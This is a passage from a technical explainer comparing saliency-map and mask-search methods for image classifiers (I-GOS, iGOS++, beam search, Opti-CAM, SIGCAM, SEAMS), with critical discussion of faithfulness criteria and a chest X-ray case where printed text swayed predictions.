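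For the random-label test, Khorram and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The heatmaps for the two networks looked clearly different, and only those for the network trained on correct labels were meaningful. They show a few examples but don't measure the difference.

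A map that passes these checks does more than trace the edges in the picture, but it may still mark the wrong pixels, since a wrong map can also change with the network. Daroya and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably predict how randomising part of a network should affect its explanations, so they use earlier stages of ordinary training instead.

### Criteria that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue against treating one of the many tests as correct and the others as imperfect substitutes. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input, and show that this definition does not specify exactly what an explanation means.

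They compare three measures. Let s be the class score and R the set of features that an explanation selects.

- Sufficiency is s(full input) − s(only R). Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is s(full input) − s(input without R). Higher is better.
- Infidelity is the average squared error when the heatmap's values predict how much the score falls after a random perturbation. Lower is better.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of these measures, there is a model and an input with two explanations that the measures rank in opposite orders. The averages in the ResNet50 table show a similar reversal at 7×7, where Grad-CAM has a better deletion score than iGOS++ but a worse insertion score.

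Infidelity also differs from deletion and insertion because it depends on the scale of a heatmap's values. Multiplying a heatmap by 10 leaves the order of its pixels unchanged, so its deletion and insertion scores stay the same, but the changes it predicts in the model's score become ten times larger. The values in an I-GOS map run from 0 to 1 and record how strongly the search hid each pixel. They are not estimates of score changes, so a poor infidelity score would not show that the map ranks pixels badly.

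Shanklin and colleagues express eight published criteria in a common form, which specifies the altered inputs that a criterion compares, how it judges each response and how it combines the judgements. Insertion tests whether evidence is sufficient, while criteria that remove features, such as deletion, test whether it is necessary. Sufficiency and necessity are different claims, so a better measuring procedure can't settle the disagreement between the criteria. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of criterion has to depend on the intended use of the explanation.

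The framework helps with some uses more than others. An engineer can use insertion to test whether a watermark alone can trigger a prediction, or deletion to test whether the network would still work without it. For someone who wants to know "what the network looked at", the framework doesn't determine which test is better.

Elisha and colleagues add that the usual tests cover only the question "Why this class?", but users often want to know why the network chose one class over another. To test a map of the reasons for choosing class B over class A, they remove its top 10% to 90% of pixels in steps of 10% and compute the area under the curve of p_A − p_B, where p is the softmax probability and a higher area is better.

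Suppose a network gives "sports car" a probability of 0.6 and "convertible" 0.3. Removing the wheels lowers these to 0.3 and 0.1, while removing the roof changes them to 0.35 and 0.5. At this point on the curve, a map that marks the wheels does slightly better on the ordinary deletion test, because 0.3 is lower than 0.35. A map that marks the roof does clearly better on the contrastive test, because the probability of "convertible" minus that of "sports car" is 0.15 without the roof and −0.2 without the wheels. Both I-GOS and iGOS++ optimise the score of a single class, so their maps are not designed to explain such a contrast.

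### A printed letter on chest X-rays

Khorram and colleagues also used iGOS++ to look for errors in a medical classifier. They trained a network on COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays with 13,786 training and 1,572 validation images, to distinguish COVID-19, pneumonia and normal lungs. In a few cases, a 32×32 iGOS++ heatmap highlighted a letter "R" printed on the X-ray, which an 8×8 Grad-CAM map of the same image did not localise.

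Resolution probably explains much of this difference. One cell of an 8×8 map covers 1.6% of the image, and one cell of a 32×32 map covers 0.1%, so a small letter can have a cell to itself only in the finer map. Khorram and colleagues don't show iGOS++ at 8×8 or another fine-grained method at 32×32. The case therefore shows that a detailed map is useful, but it doesn't show that iGOS++ is better than RISE or the 2017 mask method.

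They then tested the suspicion by editing images. When they revealed only the top 6% of pixels in one X-ray, which included the letter, the network still predicted COVID-19 with 43% confidence, not much above the 33% that an even split among three classes would give. In other examples, blurring the top 12% of pixels changed the prediction from COVID-19 to another class.

Khorram and colleagues also tested the influence of text without using the heatmap. They heavily blurred a few X-rays from patients with COVID-19 or pneumonia, and the network classified all of them as normal. When they restored only the printed text, using boxes from an automatic text detector, the network classified every one as COVID-19, including those from pneumonia patients. This is strong evidence that text could influence the network, because nothing else in the image had changed. The test doesn't show how often text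 decided the prediction on unblurred X-rays.

Finally, they removed the text from all the training and validation images, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and trained the network again.

| Data | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With text | 95.19 | 93.81 | 95.75 | 91.85 |
| Text removed | 95.93 | 95.08 | 95.70 | 94.49 |

Recall, the share of actual cases the network finds, rose by 2.64 percentage points. Precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell by 0.05 points, although the paper's abstract states that both improved significantly. The gain in accuracy is equivalent to classifying about 12 more of the 1,572 validation images correctly.

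The improvement is consistent with the network having relied on text, but the experiment is too limited to confirm this. Khorram and colleagues report the best F1 score on the validation set, so they used the same images to select the result and to measure it. They give one result for each version of the data, and two training runs can differ by chance. They also removed the text from the validation images, so the scores in the two rows come from different versions of the images.

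Running the original network on the cleaned images would have shown how much it depended on the text. X-rays from a hospital that contributed no training data would have been a better test of whether the new network had learned to recognise the disease. Filling in the text may also leave faint traces, and if text was more common in one class, the new network could learn to use those traces instead.

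## Other ways of reaching better masks

Integrated gradients change the direction of a mask search. Other methods search over whole regions, restrict the shapes a mask can take, start from a better mask or rewrite the objective. Several of them don't use integrated gradients, so their results help show how much of the problem can be solved without them.

### Beam search over 49 patches

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) use the beam search mentioned earlier to find minimal sufficient regions of an image. They show or hide each patch in a 7×7 grid. A minimal sufficient region keeps at least 90% of the network's confidence on the full image, but would fall below that level if any one of its patches were removed.

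The grid has 2^49 subsets, or about 560 trillion. At 1,000 images per second, trying them all would take almost 18,000 years, and trying only the regions of exactly ten patches would take 95 days. Beam search tries far fewer. With a beam width of 15, it works as follows.

1. Average an existing heatmap over each patch and take the 15 highest-ranked patches as 15 separate regions.
2. Extend each region by one patch, trying in turn the 15 highest-ranked patches that it does not yet contain. This gives 225 candidates.
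3. Run the network on every candidate and keep the 15 with the highest class probability.
4. Repeat until the regions are sufficient and minimal.

Growing a region to ten patches takes nine rounds, or about 2,000 forward passes, and no gradients.

Keeping several regions helps when regions are strong evidence only in combination. Suppose a patch of grass alone gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.10 and each wheel alone gives 0.05, but the two wheels together give 0.95. A search that keeps only the best region would continue from the grass, while one that keeps the best three can also continue from each wheel and reach 0.95 in the next round.

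Beam search can still miss regions, partly because it relies on a heatmap to guide it. With these settings, any ten-patch region it finds must consist of patches that the heatmap ranks in the top 24.

On VGG, about 80% of the images had a sufficient region of at most ten patches, or 20% of the image. Regions of the same size from Grad-CAM or I-GOS were sufficient for about 50% of the images. Shitole and colleagues report using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, while Li reports 5,000.

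Beam search is slower than I-GOS and scales badly to finer grids. With a beam width of 15, it took 28 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for I-GOS on the same graphics card. On a 28×28 grid, 20% of the image is 157 patches, and growing a region to that size would take about 35,000 forward passes. Li therefore prefers search at very low resolutions but sees a use for iGOS++ at high ones.

### What the gap says about local optima

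Li believes non-convexity causes the gap. If so, I-GOS misses a good mask for roughly 30% of images, even with only 49 cells to choose from. But other differences between the methods could produce the same gap.

Evidence that is necessary for recognition may not be sufficient for it. Suppose the network recognises an object from patches 1 and 2 together, or from patches 3 and 4 together. The smallest deletion that prevents recognition hides one patch from each pair, such as 1 and 3. But the network can't recognise the object from patches 1 and 3 alone, because neither pair is complete. Even a perfect search of the I-GOS objective would therefore fail a test of sufficiency. iGOS++ would have been a fairer comparison because its objective includes sufficiency.

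Filling hidden patches with black may also put I-GOS at a disadvantage. Shitole and colleagues did this in their main experiments, while I-GOS normally optimises its masks with a blurred baseline. When they blurred the patches instead, beam search found small sufficient regions for more images.

Beam search also tries many regions of each size on the network and keeps the best, whereas a heatmap gives a single ranking. Grad-CAM did about as badly as I-GOS, even though it runs no search and so can't get stuck in a local optimum. A gap this large can therefore arise without local optima.

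A more direct test would be to run beam search on the I-GOS objective. If beam search found a 7×7 mask with a lower objective value than the mask from I-GOS, I-GOS must have missed a better solution. Neither paper reports this comparison.

### Several sufficient regions in one image

With a beam width of 15, Shitole and colleagues found between two and five sufficient regions for 18% of images if the regions could not overlap, and for 31% if two regions could share one patch. The 31% matches the "about 30%" that Li reports. It falls to 26% with a beam width of 3, so a beam wider than 15 might raise it further.

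These percentages are hard to reconcile with the averages in the same paper. The paper reports an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image, with two as the most common number, but by the percentages 79% of images have exactly one. The percentages support the claim that many images have several sufficient regions, but not that the typical image does.

A single heatmap can't show how the network combines patches, because it gives each patch only one number. It may mark patches A and B equally whether the network needs both or either one is enough. Covering only A should lower the network's score in the first case but not in the second.

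Shitole and colleagues therefore display the regions as a structured attention graph. The top level shows up to three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each region branches down into versions of it with one patch removed, shown with the network's confidence in each. They keep removing patches until the confidence falls below 40%.

In one example, VGG classified a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart because of a fence. The fence alone gave "shopping cart" a probability of 52%, while the fence and its reflection together gave more than 83%. The reflection was not enough on its own. A heatmap marking both areas couldn't show that the reflection counted only as additional evidence.

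To test whether the graphs help people, Shitole and colleagues divided 60 engineering students into three groups. Each student saw ten photographs, along with two versions of each that had different parts covered, and predicted which version the network would classify with more confidence. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. According to Li, the graph raised accuracy from 57% without an explanation to 86%, while both heatmaps lowered it slightly.

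This is a large effect, but the task suited the graph. The questions asked about covered images, and the graph lists the network's confidence for covered images, although not for the exact ones in the questions. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it, and without this feature accuracy was only 66%. Li adds that the images in the study had multiple explanations, which is where a single heatmap should do worst. Students also took about 70% longer with the graph than with a heatmap.

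### Opti-CAM: weighting feature maps

A mask search can also adjust something other than individual pixels. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, build the heatmap from the network's feature maps, as Grad-CAM does, but find the weights by optimisation. For feature maps A^k and adjustable numbers u_k, the heatmap is

S = Σ_k softmax(u)_k · A^k

The search enlarges S to the size of the image, rescales it, multiplies the image by the result, and adjusts u to maximise the raw class score. This is a preservation game with a black baseline. It has no size or smoothness penalty and does not use integrated gradients.

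The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 feature maps, so the search adjusts 2,048 weights instead of the 50,176 values in a 224×224 mask. That is still more than the 784 values in a 28×28 mask. The mask's shape is restricted more strongly, because every mask is a weighted average of coarse feature maps. This prevents fine adversarial patterns, but it also stops the mask from following thin parts of an object, such as a leg.

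Opti-CAM does very well on the quantity it optimises. On ResNet50, multiplying the image by its heatmap gave an Average Drop of 1.5%, compared with 12.2% for Grad-CAM. The useless Fake-CAM also does well on Average Drop, so Zhang, Torres and colleagues add a measure called Average Gain, which increases when the class probability rises. Fake-CAM scores 1.6% on it, Grad-CAM 17.6% and Opti-CAM 68.8%.

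On the deletion and insertion tests for ResNet50, Opti-CAM does worse than Grad-CAM, with 0.197 against 0.147 in deletion and 0.620 against 0.663 in insertion. Zhang, Torres and colleagues object that these tests favour small, compact maps, which Opti-CAM has no penalty to encourage. But even with fewer variables and a successful optimisation, Opti-CAM did not rank pixels better than Grad-CAM, which uses the same kind of feature maps without any search.

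### SIGCAM: starting from a Grad-CAM map

*A Novel Visual Interpretability for Deep Neural Networks by Optimizing Activation Maps* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) keeps I-GOS and its integrated gradients but changes the starting mask. The method, SIGCAM, first computes a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies each gradient by the activation at the same cell before averaging. It rescales this map to between 0 and 1, sets every value below 0.7 to zero and multiplies the rest by 0.15. It then enlarges the map to 28×28 and subtracts it from 1 to get the starting mask. For the first five iterations, I-GOS uses a less blurred baseline to make the search smoother.

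The starting mask hides even the most important cells by at most 15%, whereas Fong and Vedaldi's disc hides its centre completely. A mask this faint may still be enough to start a successful search. In the earlier example with two copies of the object, ordinary gradient descent hides both copies if their mask values add up to less than 1.8. If the Grad-CAM map marks both copies fully, each has a mask value of 0.85 and the sum is 1.7, so the search succeeds. If the map marks only one copy, the sum is 1.85 and the search returns to the unmasked image.

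Zhang, Rao and Yang tested the starting mask with both I-GOS and the 2017 method, on 5,000 ImageNet images and the network Inception v3:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1792 | 0.6604 |
| 2017 mask method | 0.1270 | 0.4921 |
| I-GOS | 0.0876 | 0.5725 |
| Grad-CAM, then 2017 mask method | 0.1190 | 0.6258 |
| Grad-CAM, then I-GOS | 0.0897 | 0.6547 |
| SIGCAM | 0.0991 | 0.6757 |

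These figures come close to the missing test of integrated gradients because they compare the two searches from the same kind of start. With their usual starts, I-GOS leads the 2017 method by 0.080 in insertion and 0.039 in deletion. When both start from Grad-CAM, its lead shrinks to 0.029 on each measure. So a good start can give the 2017 method much of I-GOS's advantage in insertion, but less of its advantage in deletion. The remaining lead could come from integrated gradients, although the two methods also differ in how they choose their steps.

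The better start doesn't seem to help I-GOS escape poor local optima of its own objective. That objective rewards deletion, and the deletion score gets slightly worse, from 0.0876 to 0.0897. Almost all the gain is in insertion, where Grad-CAM was already good. The search probably ends at a different mask that keeps more of Grad-CAM's connected regions and is about as good at deletion. The paper doesn't give the final objective values, which would settle this.

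On the full validation set, SIGCAM has a higher insertion score than I-GOS on all three networks tested. It scores higher than Grad-CAM only on Inception v3, and on VGG19 it scores 0.4254 against Grad-CAM's 0.5350. In a pointing game on MSCOCO that used object outlines instead of boxes, SIGCAM scored 38.64%, I-GOS 35.72% and Grad-CAM 25.78%.

### Optimising the order of the pixels

The size penalty causes trouble in several of the earlier examples, because it can hold the search at the unmasked image. In 2024, Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency as a Schedule*, removed it by optimising masks of many sizes at once. The search adjusts one array of values, P, which acts as a schedule for revealing the image. After smoothing P, it produces 20 masks

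m_k = σ(P − t_k)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A high threshold t_k leaves only the highest-ranked pixels visible. At every step, the method recalculates the thresholds so that the masks cover about 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 100% of the image. Each mask contains all the smaller ones. The search then minimises

Σ_k [f_c(Φ(I, 1 − m_k)) − f_c(Φ(I, m_k))]

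with the raw class score as f_c. The second term rewards a schedule that reveals the evidence early, and the first rewards one whose highest-ranked pixels destroy the prediction when hidden. Since the sizes of the masks are fixed, no mask can improve its score by growing.

I-GOS also computes gradients on a series of 20 masks, but these are fainter copies of the current mask. Halfway through the series, I-GOS shows the network the currently visible parts at half strength, while the schedule shows about half the pixels at nearly full strength. Singh and Namboodiri also object that I-GOS stops at the current mask instead of continuing to the full image.

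The two approaches are more alike at the start than they look. If all values of P are equal, each m_k shows the whole image at a single strength v, much like the images on the integrated-gradients line. In the two-copy example, the score's derivative is 1 − v for each copy and 0 for the background, so the first step moves both copies up the schedule. The method gets the same kind of information from partly hidden images as integrated gradients does, though it doesn't use integrated gradients by name.

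Singh and Namboodiri tested their method on three collections of small pictures, with two networks each. It had the best score in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions were on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With VGG16 on CIFAR-100, for example, its insertion score was 0.677 and its deletion score 0.151, compared with 0.543 and 0.273 for integrated gradients. They filled removed pixels differently in the test than in the search, which makes the result more convincing. But none of the methods they scored it against searches for a mask. For iGOS++ and extremal perturbations, which do, they show only example pictures from ImageNet.

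The method also takes a lot of computation. The ImageNet experiments used 800 iterations with 20 masks, which means at least 16,000 masked images, about 60 times as many as in a typical I-GOS run.

### Extending iGOS++ to answers in words

Xing and colleagues adapted iGOS++ to vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in free text. These models return no single class score, so the mask search needs another quantity to lower and raise. The average probability of all the words in the answer would not work well, because many words can be predicted from the ones before them. For example, once a model has produced the beginning of "Leonardo da Vinci", it can complete the name without using the image.

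The method therefore compares the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the original image with its probability given a fully blurred one. If the first token of the name has a probability of 0.90 given the original image and 0.01 given the blurred one, the logarithm of the ratio is about 4.5. If a later token has a probability of 0.99 in both cases, the logarithm is 0. The method keeps the tokens whose log ratio is above a threshold and uses the sum of their log-probabilities as f.

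The search then uses the single mask and the fading penalty described earlier. The penalty is proportional to e^(−γt)·‖1 − M‖₂, where t is the iteration number. This follows graduated non-convexity, an approach that starts with a nearly convex problem and gradually restores the original one.

There is little evidence that this penalty avoids local optima. It improved the insertion score on one of three sets of questions, from 0.794 to 0.811, and left the other two unchanged. Its effect on the deletion score was small and in one case slightly harmful. At ten times the chosen weight, the penalty made both scores much worse on all three sets. It is also lowest when the mask hides nothing, so early in the run it pulls the mask towards the unmasked image, where the search in the two-copy example gets stuck.

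The complete method had the best deletion and insertion scores for all three models and all four question sets in the main comparison. With LLaVA-OneVision on the MMVP set, for instance, its insertion score was 0.778, compared with 0.589 for the best competing method. As with iGOS++, both scores measure what the method optimises. The published objective contains plain scores instead of averages over faded masks, and Xing and colleagues don't say whether they kept integrated gradients for computing the steps.

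### SEAMS: preserving a transformer's output

SEAMS (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026, *What Pixels Are Enough?*) is a mask search that does not use integrated gradients. It looks for a small region of the image that keeps some output g of the network close to its original value, where g can be a class probability or one of a vision transformer's internal representations of the image. It minimises the squared difference between g on the masked image and on the original, plus a penalty on the visible area.

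The mask comes from an array of positive numbers u and an adjustable budget α:

M = clip(α · u / mean(u), 0, 1)

where clip replaces values outside 0 to 1 with the nearest limit. Take four pixels and a budget of 0.25. If all four values of u are equal, every mask value is 0.25. If u is 0, 0, 0 and 8, the mask is 0, 0, 0 and 1. Pixels therefore compete for a limited amount of visibility, and in practice most mask values end up near 0 or 1.

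The method fills the hidden area with a mixture of two copies of the photograph, one blurred and the other rotated, twisted and recoloured at random in every step. It also crops, rotates and recolours the masked image before giving it to the network, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel values is unlikely to survive.

SEAMS updates its mask using ordinary gradients and Adam. The search starts with equal values of u and a budget of 0.25, so the first image is one quarter photograph, one quarter distorted copy and one half blur. This start avoids the flat region around the unmasked image. In the two-copy example, the score's derivative for each copy is 0.75 when both mask values are 0.25, and 0 when both are 1. SEAMS can therefore get a useful gradient from a single partly hidden image, without averaging gradients over a line of images.

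Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with other methods on two vision transformers. The first test removes the least relevant pixels first and measures the area under the probability curve. The second keeps only the top 10% of pixels, fills in the rest using the ROAD method and records the class probability. Higher is better in both, and all values are percentages.

| Method | Removal, ViT-B/16 | Removal, DeiT-III-B/16 | Top 10%, ViT-B/16 | Top 10%, DeiT-III-B/16 |
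|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 65.3 | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 56.5 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |

SEAMS clearly beats iGOS++ on both tests, so a mask search doesn't need integrated gradients to do well. The comparison doesn't show that integrated gradients are useless, because the methods also differ in their objective, filling and optimiser. Both tests measure sufficiency, which is all SEAMS optimises, while iGOS++ also optimises for deletion. But extremal perturbations also look for sufficient regions and did worse than iGOS++, so this difference in goals can't be the whole explanation.

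Another weakness of the second test is that most of the top 10% of pixels would be ones that the search had pushed towards zero. On ten images, SEAMS masks for the class probability on ViT-B/16 had an average budget of only 1.5% of the image. This weakness may explain why, on 100 images, the score fell from 79.6% after 50 steps to 73.1% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues point out that a sparser mask ranks fewer pixels. The 50-step version took 4.9 seconds per image, compared with 49.4 seconds for 500 steps and about 22 seconds for iGOS++.

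Repeated runs gave similar but not identical masks. On a smaller transformer, masks from five random seeds had an average overlap of 0.62 (the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover). At that overlap, two masks of equal size share about three quarters of their area. Trędowicz and colleagues describe this as stability across random initialisations, but their published procedure always starts from the same flat mask, so the seeds seem to change only the random distortions. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a different starting mask would produce a different final mask.

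Like the preservation game in the example with two dogs, SEAMS usually marks only one or a few of several similar objects, such as the strawberries in a basket. A user could conclude that the other strawberries don't matter, when any one of them might have been enough.
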